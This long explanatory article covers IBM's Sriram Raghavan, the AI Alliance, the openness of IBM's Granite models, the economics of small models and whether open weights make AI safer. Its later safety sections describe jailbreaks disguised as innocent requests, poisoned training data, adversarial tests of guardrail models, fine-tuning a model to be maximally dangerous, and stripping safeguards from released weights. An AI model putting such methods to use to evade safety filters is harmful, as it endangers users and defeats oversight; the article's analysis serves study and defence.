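# Sriram Raghavan and IBM's case for open AI models

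## Who is Sriram Raghavan, and what is the AI Alliance?

Sriram Raghavan is a computer scientist and IBM executive. As Vice President for AI at IBM Research, he became one of the company's public advocates of open AI development, which means publishing AI models so that outsiders can download, study and change them. He argued for it in the press in December 2023, when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and public agencies that promotes open development. IBM has a commercial stake in open development because it publishes its own family of mostly small models, Granite, and sells software and services related to them.

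### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process repeats across an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, a computer combines the question with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model without its maker's permission, and can train it further for purposes the maker never intended.

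The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself or shares them only with licensed partners. Everyone else sends text to the developer's service and gets text back, so the developer can turn customers away, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all worked this way in 2023. Weiss (2023) reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* that they gave competition and safety as their reasons. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer gives up most of its control by releasing them, because it cannot recall the copies.

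Open-source AI is a stricter standard. The term comes from software, where it describes code that anyone may examine, modify and build upon (Fortune, 2023). An AI model has more parts than a program. People can learn little from reading the weights, which do not show what data the developer used or how. Advocates of the stricter standard therefore also ask for the code, a permissive licence and information about the training data. Computer scientists disagree about which of these a developer must publish and which limits on use it may keep.

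### Raghavan's career

Raghavan studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and at Stanford University. He began his IBM career at the Almaden Research Center in San Jose, California, where he led research on natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language), data management and distributed systems, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sriram Raghavan*. He then directed IBM's research laboratory in India and was the company's chief technology officer for India and South Asia. As Vice President for AI, he led more than 750 researchers and engineers worldwide and was the IBM chair of the laboratory that the company runs with MIT. Besides making the case for openness, he was responsible for moving IBM Research's work into the company's software business.

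By late May 2026, Raghavan had become General Manager of IBM Software in India, according to *Sriram Raghavan*, a biography in IBM's India newsroom. He runs software engineering and product management there across several development centres. He also heads the Software Innovation Lab, a global group that works with IBM Research to turn research results into products. He still speaks for the company, and in Business Standard's *AI will create more software, transform developers' roles* (2026), published on 2 November, he discussed how AI agents will affect programmers' work.

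### The launch of the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. The launch statement lists 57 organizations, including IBM and Meta. The companies included AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony and Red Hat, which IBM owns. The start-ups included Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Eighteen universities also signed up, as did CERN, the Linux Foundation, NASA and the US National Science Foundation.

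The companies that led the field did not join the alliance. Ausick (2023), in *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI's Good Guys*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia as missing. Darío Gil, then head of IBM Research, complained to Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI. When Weiss asked which ones, Gil said Weiss already knew.

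The launch statement set out six aims:

- to build benchmarks and evaluation tools, including a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools;
- to advance open models, among them multilingual and scientific ones;
- to strengthen the software that AI chips depend on;
- to support AI skills and academic research;
- to inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation";
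- to encourage safe open development through initiatives and events.

Some of these suit particular members well. Better shared software for AI chips would help AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete against Nvidia, the market leader, which is not a member. "Precision regulation" is IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk instead of regulating the technology itself. The Alliance's programme included it from the first day.

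The Alliance had little central organization. Members would start projects and run them independently, and others could join as they saw fit. The statement promised working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee, but Gil told Weiss that the governance details were still unsettled and might lead to a separate non-profit. In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Raghavan put the members' combined research capacity at tens of billions of dollars. That figure describes what the members had between them, not money they had pledged to the Alliance.

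Raghavan was one of several people at IBM who explained the launch. Besides talking to Lazzaro for Fortune, he gave an interview to the technology site VentureBeat, preserved in AIPressRoom's *IBM, Meta launch AI Alliance with over 50 tech members*. He said it was a coincidence that the launch came just after OpenAI had fired and reinstated its chief executive, and while the European Union was in final negotiations over its AI Act. He said discussions had begun over the summer in response to a shift towards proprietary development and to debates about risk that might stifle innovation. He did not deny that models in anyone's hands carry risks, but he objected to leaving development to a few companies and then over-regulating it.

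Credit for building the Alliance belongs mainly to Raghavan's colleague Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation. According to his speaker biography, The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata*, he led its creation and launch with Meta. Such biographies tend to be generous, but other evidence supports this account. *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (Shein, 2023) shows that Annunziata answered reporters' questions on launch day, and he has led the organisation since. As of August 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* did not list Raghavan among its directors and staff. These accounts support describing him as a senior advocate of the Alliance at its launch, but not as its founder.

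### The dispute over the word "open"

When Lazzaro asked how the Alliance defined "open", Raghavan declined to state a position for it. He said openness came in degrees, and that a working group should decide what the levels are, how to classify a model, and what developers should have to open completely. He suggested a framework for releasing models at different levels of openness.

The idea is sensible because a developer can publish weights without data, or data without a permissive licence, and one word covers all those cases badly. But the answer came from a group co-founded by Meta, the company that researchers then most often accused of misusing the word. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source and let people download the weights, but the licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta's permission, and Meta did not publish the training data. Lazzaro quoted a paper from that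 summer in which researchers described the open-source claim as "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The Alliance's launch statement listed Llama 2 among the most used "open models", a looser term that avoids the dispute over "open source".

Lazzaro worried that Meta, having failed to meet the older ideal, was now helping to rewrite it in a way that could benefit incumbents. If "open" has several grades, a large company can keep the restrictions that protect its business and still claim some grade of openness. She also thought the other members could counterbalance Meta, since CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions had no obvious reason to do it favours.

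A scale that records separately whether the weights, code, data and licence are open would expose a half-open model, which a single flattering label would hide. The idea of a scale also had supporters with nothing to gain from Meta's licence. A year later Ivan Yamschikov, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, described openness as a spectrum in TechRadar's *Knowledge and community*, and used the point to mock developers whose case for their closed models amounted to "trust me bro".

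The AI Alliance set up its first two working groups in early 2024, one on tools for AI safety and trust and the other on policy advocacy. Neither dealt with the definition, which Lazzaro had understood to be the Alliance's first priority.

### What the Alliance has produced

The AI Alliance had 117 member organisations from 22 countries in September 2024, according to Annunziata (2024) in *Open Source AI*. TechRadar reported more than 140 that December, and Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* reported 205 across 29 countries by July 2026.

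The project counts are harder to interpret. TechRadar reported 93 active projects for December 2024, while the Stony Brook notice cites more than 30 open projects. The difference may reflect a real decline or just a stricter way of counting. The AI Alliance now presents a prioritised selection of projects and separates "managed" projects, which it owns, from "supported" projects, which its members lead.

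Two of the finished products in the AI Alliance's catalogue are SemiKong, a language model tuned for the semiconductor industry, and Docling, a program that converts PDFs and other documents into a form AI systems can use. Aitomatic, a small industrial AI company, was a principal developer of SemiKong, and IBM Research was the principal developer of Docling. Both products are usable, but they are largely members' work, and it is hard to know how much of it would have happened without the Alliance.

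The non-profit that Gil had mentioned eventually became two. The AI Alliance (2025) announced on 20 June that it had incorporated a research and education charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and a technology and advocacy trade association under section 501(c)(6). The trade association can lobby far more freely, and in August 2026 the AI Alliance gave it the job of raising money for open-source projects as well as policy work. The 2025 announcement described the charity as "registered", but in late November 2026 the AI Alliance's *Blogs* still carried a notice that the charity's application for tax exemption was pending.

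Control has also moved towards IBM. In 2025 Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative were to co-chair both boards. By August 2026 Annunziata chaired the charity's board and was the only director listed for the association, and no one from Meta was on either board. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, sat on the charity's board, but by then he had left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs.

### Project Tapestry

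The AI Alliance (2026) launched its most ambitious project, Project Tapestry, on 8 April, with LeCun as chief science adviser. Tapestry is meant to let institutions and countries jointly train a model without handing over their data. LeCun's starting point is that open-weight models are limited because most of the world only downloads them, and hardly anyone outside a few companies shapes how they are made.

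About 30 people worked on the design in Paris in May, and the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes the cycle they settled on. Each partner receives a copy of the shared model, trains it on its own data and machines, and sends back the changes in the weights but not the data. The project reviews those changes, merges them into the shared model and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. Partners can also adapt the model for themselves and keep the result. Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, the chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture," meaning that no partner should lose what it helped to build because another changed its business strategy.

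Keeping data local does not by itself keep it secret, since changes in a model's weights can reveal something about the text it was trained on. The project has assigned this problem to a provisional work group on security and privacy, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site. Tapestry wants to open up how open-weight models are made, but it will start from an existing one and build its own base model once it has enough computing power and data, according to the same site.

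The work finished so far is a first trial, completed on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, an Indian public AI programme, and Monash University in Australia took part. The four sites were in India, Australia and the United States, and they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* overview reports several difficulties. Merging less often saves network traffic, but with the same total training and half as many merges, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and absorbed only a couple of its partner's updates. Local training did continue when a connection dropped.

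An attempt to give a model a particular culture's values was less successful. Further training on culturally grounded text changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. This is a serious gap for a project that promises countries models aligned with their own values, and the Alliance made closing it a goal for the next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026.

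Everything beyond that was still a plan in late November. Under the roadmap, the partners would train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, with early use by governments and industry in the first half of 2027. They would attempt a model to rival the best in the world in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if they can find the computing power, data and money.

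## How open are IBM's Granite models, and how much can small models do?

Through its Granite models, IBM practises the open development that Raghavan defends. An early open release, in May 2024, was a set of code-writing models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. *Granite Code Models* (2024) acknowledges Raghavan among the IBM leaders who supported the researchers. Granite 3.0, a general language model with versions of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, followed in October 2024. By April 2025, IBM had updated it three times, adding support for longer inputs, step-by-step reasoning, image understanding and speech transcription.

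Transformers, the standard kind of language model, store intermediate results for every earlier word, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. Granite 4.0, released on 2 October 2025, combined transformer layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, and IBM claimed that this cut memory needs by more than 70%. IBM returned to ordinary transformers for its next two generations of language models, Granite 4.1 and 4.2. Granite 4.2, the newest, was released on 25 August 2026 and has versions with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters.

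In late 2026 IBM also released small models that read document pages as images. AIAIAI.FYI's news listing *Open source* lists Granite Docling V2, which converts documents and comes in versions of 500 million and 2 billion parameters, and Granite Embedding Vision R2, a 748-million-parameter model for searching page images.

### What IBM publishes and what it withholds

Anyone can download Granite's weights, but IBM hasn't released most of the training data. The table below draws on IBM's disclosures, mostly about the Granite 3 series, and on Kili Technology's *IBM Granite 4.2 Training Data, Stage by Stage*. Kili sells data-labelling services, but it cites IBM documents for its figures.

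| Layer | What IBM publishes | What IBM withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished models | Some intermediate versions, which only its subsidiary Red Hat receives |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification | Commercial use of one speech model |
| Code | Code for running, tuning and pre-training the models | Any differences between the public and internal training code |
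| Training data | A recipe for filtering web pages, and a large set of synthetic code | Licensed and in-house data, and the fine-tuning examples for Granite 4.2 |
| Data documentation | Dataset names and links for Granite 3; shares by broad category for Granite 4.2 | Names of most individual datasets in Granite 4.2, as of 9 September 2026 |

The speech model is a recent exception to IBM's usual licence. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes two versions, one of which IBM limits to non-commercial use because of restrictions on its training data.

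For Granite 3, IBM named its five largest public data sources and the four organizations that licensed data to it. An outsider could collect the public data but not rebuild the whole training set. IBM says it does not distribute the data because it has to respect the licences.

IBM has disclosed less about Granite 4.2. Its *Granite 4.2* documentation advertises "full transparency disclosures", but on 9 September the folder for the list of datasets contained only a notice that the files were in preparation. Kili also found no statement of IBM's legal basis for using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied about 59% of the data in the first and largest training phase. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says the company's researchers avoided copyrighted content. That is hard to reconcile with heavy use of a web archive, since copyright covers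 most web pages by default.

IBM has shared its tools more freely. According to All Things Open's *Why small models are making a big impact in AI accessibility*, it gave three projects to the Linux Foundation: Docling, the document converter in the AI Alliance's catalogue; Data Prep Kit, which removes duplicates, abusive text and low-quality pages from training data; and BeeAI, a framework for building and coordinating AI agents. Raghavan said Data Prep Kit lets outsiders follow the same cleaning steps as IBM even if they start from different data.

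### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An outside assessment supports much of IBM's claim to be transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while the average was about 41.

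The index measures disclosure, which is different from openness or safety. A company can earn a point by explaining why it withholds something. IBM earned one by stating that its contract with a data supplier, Webhose, forbids it from revealing what it paid. It earned another for giving outsiders access to its training data, although the only independent party with access was an auditor. But IBM also satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and it gave many concrete figures. For example, it put the cost of building the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run.

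IBM missed one point in the index because it had not measured how much of its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate Granite. A model can do well on a test if it has already seen the questions, so benchmark scores are hard to interpret without this check. No company in the index adequately disclosed this overlap. IBM promised to measure it for Granite 4, but Kili found no description of any procedure for removing test questions from Granite 4.2's training data.

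The score is also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assesses Granite 3.3, so its score of 95 does not reflect the thinner documentation of Granite 4.2.

Developers of open-weight models scored very differently on the index. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are more influential, averaged 30.

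### Raghavan's case for small models

Raghavan's argument begins with cost. In SiliconANGLE's *Boosting business ROI* (2024), he said companies want the most efficient way to get a result and need AI that works across their own machines and rented ones. IBM calls a small model chosen or tuned for a particular business task "fit-for-purpose". Raghavan said Granite 3.0 could handle the basic tasks in most business uses, such as summarizing and classifying documents and answering questions from retrieved text.

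The interview took place at an IBM event for which theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video operation, was a paid media partner. According to its disclosure, IBM had no editorial control. A companion note, theCUBE Research's *IBM's Granite 3.0* (2024), repeats IBM's claim that Granite can cost up to 90% less than larger models. The note does not give the prices or workloads behind that figure, so the figure is best read as a sales claim.

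The hardware advantage is easier to check. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB, and one with 750 billion takes up about 1,500 GB. The smaller model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, while the larger needs at least 19 just to hold its weights. Developers can shrink both by storing each parameter less precisely, and IBM offers 8-bit versions of Granite 4.1 that need about half the memory.

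If a model runs on one chip, a company has more choice about where to run it, including on a laptop or on its own servers, where it can keep confidential documents. At All Things Open in 2025, Raghavan summed this up as "small is the new big" and argued that models for standard hardware let more developers take part.

Parameter counts can mislead, though. Soon after the release of Granite 4.0, Raghavan gave a talk at the University of Notre Dame, recorded in ThinkND's *Generative Computing*. He said Granite 4.0 Small had nine billion parameters and would run on most laptops and on an L40S, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. According to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, the model has 32 billion parameters and uses nine billion of them at a time. That saves computation, but a computer normally still has to hold all 32 billion in memory. They take about 64 GB at 16 bits each, too much for the L40S,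 and 32 GB at 8 bits, still too much for most laptops.

Raghavan also does not think small models can do everything. At Notre Dame he predicted that a large model would plan and coordinate the work while many small ones did the individual tasks. He expected medium-sized models, which need several chips, to lose out to both. IBM had just announced a partnership with Anthropic, a developer of closed models, to provide the large models. With this division of work, a company can use open models for much of its work and still depend on a closed one for the hardest part. He said some of IBM's clients already judge their teams by how little text they send to the largest model.

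### Training directly, or learning from other models

By 2026 Raghavan was also making an argument about how developers should train small models. Developers commonly use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. According to the description of Eye on AI's *Why IBM Is Betting Everything on Small AI Models* (2026), he explained that IBM instead trained Granite directly with reinforcement learning, for reasons that included safety and data lineage. Data lineage is the record of where training data came from and how it was processed, and a developer cannot complete that record when distilling from a model whose training data is secret.

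In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This method works well for mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer. For Granite 4.1, IBM used 16 attempts per question. IBM found that training the model to be more helpful in conversation made it worse at mathematics, so it added a final round of mathematical training, which more than made up the loss.

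However, IBM trains Granite partly on examples generated by other developers' models. IBM told the transparency index that it had generated examples with Mixtral, made by the French company Mistral, and Phi, made by Microsoft. IBM used these examples to teach Granite to reason, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Mistral was among the three lowest scorers in the same index. Raghavan said at Notre Dame that IBM had built its Granite Guardian safety models by distilling a general-purpose model.

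IBM used this kind of data on a much larger scale for Granite 4.2. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) describes a system that turns public code into new training material, such as improved programs, programming problems and conversations about code. Kili reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generated this material. IBM used about 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of the synthetic code in training Granite 4.2, whose pre-training covered about 15 trillion tokens in all.

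InstructLab, an open project from IBM and Red Hat, makes the role of the teacher explicit. It uses the method set out in the 2024 paper *LAB: Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots*:

1. Contributors build a taxonomy, a branching list of skills and areas of knowledge, and write a few example questions and answers for each entry.
2. A teacher model writes many more examples that follow the same pattern.
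3. A filtering step removes faulty examples.
4. The student model trains on the rest in stages, with knowledge and skills handled separately.

The taxonomy lets people decide what the student model should learn and see which entry led to which examples. But the student still learns from text that another model wrote, so this is distillation in the ordinary sense.

Raghavan's objection therefore holds only in a narrow sense. IBM trains Granite from scratch and uses reinforcement learning for much of the later training, so Granite is not simply a compressed copy of a larger model. CodeAlchemy also starts from real code whose source IBM can record. But Mixtral and GPT-OSS still influence Granite through the examples they generated, and IBM cannot trace what those models were trained on.

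The results support Raghavan's view that better data can make up for size. IBM reports that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 matches or beats the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 Small on a range of tests. In the CodeAlchemy experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained partly on the synthetic code solved 83.5% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, while a comparable model trained on ordinary code solved 76.8%. Ordinary code still mattered. One model trained on a single type of the synthetic code scored only 5.6% on a second programming test, and adding 20% ordinary code raised that to 52.9%.

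### Spending more computation on each answer

A small model can also improve its results by using more computation when it answers, which is called inference-time scaling. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one of the ten is right about 97% of the time.

Something then has to pick out the right answer, since choosing at random brings the success rate back to 30%. For code, a program can test each attempt. For mathematics, it can sometimes check a proof, or take the most common answer if the wrong ones vary enough. A business letter or legal summary has no such simple check, so the method helps less there.

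Attempts by the same model are also rarely independent. If a model always solves 30% of the problems in a test and never solves the others, ten attempts at each problem solve no more of them than one attempt does. Extra attempts cost money too, because each one takes more computation. The computation for each word grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, so ten attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model take about as much as one by an 80-billion-parameter model. The small model still needs much less memory, so repeated attempts are worthwhile for a company that has one chip and can wait longer for answers.

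The Eye on AI description says IBM's techniques let an 8-billion-parameter model match GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on code and mathematics benchmarks. It does not name the benchmarks or give the scores, the number of attempts or the method for choosing among them, so readers cannot tell how much extra computation the match required. The comparison was also old when the episode appeared in April 2026, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024.

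Granite 4.2 uses a simpler form of the same idea. By default it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can shorten the reasoning or turn it off. This is a change for IBM, which had promoted Granite 4.1 as cheaper and more predictable because it did not use long reasoning.

### Generative computing

Raghavan also tries to get more from small models by giving them simpler tasks. He noticed that developers often build an AI agent by writing a very long prompt that mixes instructions, data and rules together in English. At Notre Dame he showed one in which the writer begged the model not to hallucinate because their career depended on it. Such prompts are hard to test and often stop working when the developer changes models. He also thought they were one reason developers needed large models, since small ones struggle to follow long prompts.

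"Generative computing" is IBM's name for treating a model as one component of an ordinary program. IBM Research has released Mellea, an experimental toolkit for this. In one of Raghavan's examples, a program prompts a model to write an email using only lower-case letters, and a short piece of ordinary code checks the result. If the check fails, the program tries again, up to a limit the developer sets, and then reports an error.

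The approach also uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves on one task without altering the main weights. A program can attach one adapter to rewrite a user's question and another to add citations to the answer. The developer calls each one like any other function. A company can then approve and maintain one base model and add abilities as it needs them.

Raghavan reported good results from two of IBM's own agents. The first checked compliance with rules. With the original prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model was only 33% accurate. After IBM rewrote the agent with Mellea, the model did as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The second agent had five prompts of about seven pages each. IBM rewrote one of them, and on that part the small model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini.

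These are two internal examples, and Raghavan did not give the number of test cases. The Llama model also improved, so part of the gain came from better software. But the idea is sound, because a few lines of code can check for capital letters more reliably and with less computation than a model of any size.

### Long and difficult tasks

The hardest test for small models is work that takes many steps, where one early mistake can ruin the result. Granite 4.2 has little independent evidence here. On 9 September 2026 Kili found no outside reproduction of IBM's main scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had only an estimated score for the largest version, and the official leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had no entry for it. IBM's own results, in percent, are still informative:

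| Test | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (multi-step work on a command line) | 20.6 | 29.2 |

Size makes little difference on the mathematics problems, which are each self-contained. On the harder software tasks, the larger model succeeds about 1.7 times as often as the smaller one but still fails two times out of three. IBM did not report scores for the 3-billion-parameter version on any of the three software tests, and it left that version out of the training stage for long agent tasks. This pattern fits Raghavan's prediction that a large model will do the planning, but it fits less well with IBM's marketing of Granite 4.2 as a model for agents that plan and carry out complex work.

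Small models also remember fewer facts. The three sizes of Granite 4.1 correctly answered only 4% to 7% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. That is a serious weakness in a general assistant, but it matters less when a company gives the model the relevant documents to work from.

The case for small models is therefore strongest for the tasks Raghavan listed in 2024: summarizing, classifying, extracting names and figures, and answering questions from supplied text. It is also strong for converting documents and making single, well-defined calls to other software. These tasks are short, and a company can test them on its own examples. It may also run them millions of times, so a small saving on each one adds up. Judging by IBM's own numbers, a company has good reason to pay for a larger model to handle long software projects and open-ended planning.

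## Does open development make AI safer?

To address the risks of open models, Raghavan argued for doing the safety work in the open as well. In his launch-day interview with VentureBeat, preserved by AIPressRoom, he proposed that institutions agree on benchmarks that define safe behavior. He also wanted the debate to cover more than "just which models are risky and what bad people will do with that". He told Lazzaro the same day that openness should extend to how people define safety, run benchmarks and exchange data.

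A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. If the benchmark is open, a university can repeat a company's test or object to its definition of harm. Otherwise the company that sells the model also writes and scores the test. This is a good argument for open testing but a weaker one for releasing weights, because outsiders can also run an open benchmark on a closed model through its developer's service. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said on launch day that shared tools could help "whether models are shared openly or not".

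David Cox, IBM Research's vice president for AI models, makes a broader case in *Open Source Wins*. He argues that no single company should own AI or decide its values, that open models keep customers from depending on one supplier, and that a model is easier to adapt when its users know how it was made. His main security argument concerns poisoned models, in which someone has planted bad behavior by tampering with the training data. He thinks genuinely open development solves this because everyone knows what data the model was trained on.

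That claim is too strong. A buyer with a list of datasets knows where to look, but someone still has to find the bad documents among trillions of words. IBM also has not named most of the datasets behind Granite 4.2. Cox does not discuss people who misuse released weights.

### What "safer" could mean

Raghavan's and Cox's arguments contain at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

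| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find faults | Faults that people found because they had the weights, and fixes that users then installed |
| Customers can audit | Audits that uncovered problems which tests through a closed service would have missed |
| Defenders gain tools | Cases where open models limited harm, weighed against attacks that used open models |
| Power is less concentrated | Organizations that can change models, or keep working, without one developer's permission |

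A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a bank might be able to inspect a model thoroughly while a criminal uses the same model to write malware.

### How Granite Guardian works

IBM's main open safety tool is Granite Guardian, a family of guardrail models, which are separate models that check the inputs and outputs of another model. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe the first versions, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They thank Raghavan for his support. The models work with open and closed language models alike:

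1. The application sends the user's prompt to Granite Guardian with a written definition of a risk.
2. Granite Guardian answers yes or no. If it answers yes, the application can block the prompt.
3. Otherwise the main model writes a response, and Granite Guardian can check that too before the user sees it.

Granite Guardian checks both prompts and responses for general harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence and unethical behavior. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. When an application answers from retrieved documents, Granite Guardian can check whether the documents are relevant and support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. Companies can add their own definitions of risk.

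Granite Guardian gives a probability with its yes or no. It adds up the probabilities of the different forms of "yes" among its 20 most likely first tokens, and does the same for "no". If the totals are *Y* and *N*, the probability of risk is *Y* / (*Y* + *N*). The company chooses the threshold for blocking text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

IBM trained Granite Guardian by fine-tuning its Granite 3.0 models on labelled examples. Three people independently labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and Granite and Mixtral models wrote the responses. IBM then asked people to label another 1,000 examples that were hard for an early version of Granite Guardian to classify.

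The researchers added synthetic examples, including harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to smash a tennis ball. They also used 24 strategies to disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, so the model would learn to recognize jailbreaks.

IBM also publishes smaller tools, including a 38-million-parameter filter for hateful, abusive and profane language, for applications that need fast responses. Its AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of risks, guided the design of Granite Guardian.

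### How well it performs

Padhi and colleagues compared the models with guardrails from Meta and Google on public datasets. The 8-billion-parameter version had the best overall AUC, 0.871. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random harmful example a higher risk score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the standard threshold, the model flagged 73.5% of the harmful examples, and 78.1% of the examples it flagged were harmful.

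Outside tests broadly support IBM's claim that its Granite Guardian models are competitive. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets in five languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places in 2025. The best one scored 86% and the best model from Nvidia or Meta scored 82%, even though IBM had trained Granite Guardian only on English.

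*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on prompts based on the EU AI Act. Two Granite Guardian models averaged 0.68 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.28. The Granite models did well compared with other filters but still made many errors.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 came third with 81.0% accuracy, behind Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 85.3% and the Allen Institute's WildGuard with 82.8%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the other prompts to 33.8% on the 145 that were new. An older Granite Guardian model had the smallest drop of the ten, at 6.5 percentage points, though a model with a small drop can still be mediocre on both sets.

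Young suspects that some developers had trained their models on the public test prompts. This is a problem for Raghavan's proposal, because developers can use an open benchmark's prompts to raise their scores. Testers can deal with this by publishing their method and some examples while keeping other prompts secret. But Young's study also shows a benefit of open weights. All ten models were publicly available, so one university researcher could run them and expose a weakness that their scores on public tests had hidden.

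### What a filter does to ordinary traffic

Most people who use an AI service ask for nothing harmful, so even a good filter produces many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter catches 900 harmful prompts and misses 100. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

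That imaginary filter is better than the original Granite Guardian. Padhi and colleagues also measured how much their 8-billion-parameter model caught when they limited its false alarms to 10% or 1% of harmless examples. Applied to the same 100,000 prompts, those rates give:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
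| Imaginary filter | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Granite Guardian, 10% false alarms | 676 | 324 | 9,900 | 6% |
| Granite Guardian, 1% false alarms | 290 | 710 | 990 | 23% |

Real traffic differs from test data, and IBM has since improved the models. Still, a company that blocks every flagged prompt will annoy many legitimate users. If it blocks few enough prompts to avoid this, it will miss most of the harmful ones. A fast filter is more useful as a first step, before a slower check by a larger model or a person.

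Granite Guardian also works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A bank that runs an open model can add the filter to protect its customers, but a criminal who runs the same model can leave it out. The developer of a closed model can impose a filter on everyone who uses its service.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

The strongest objection to Raghavan's argument is that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Outside researchers may find and report a dangerous ability, and the developer may then release a safer version, but a malicious user can keep using the old one.

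Scrutiny works well for faults that users want to get rid of, such as bias or invented facts, but poorly for abilities that some users want to keep. The usual comparison with open-source software fails for these abilities. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, its owner installs the fix and attackers lose a way in. But an attacker running a model that is found to be good at planning attacks has no reason to fix it.

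One reply is that critics should count only marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. OpenAI used this approach before it released its open-weight GPT-OSS models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-OSS to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open-weight models could do.

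This is the right kind of test because it assumes that attackers will modify the model, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Repeating the comparison is also a problem, because if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last open one, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

A second reply is that developers can remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them this material, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

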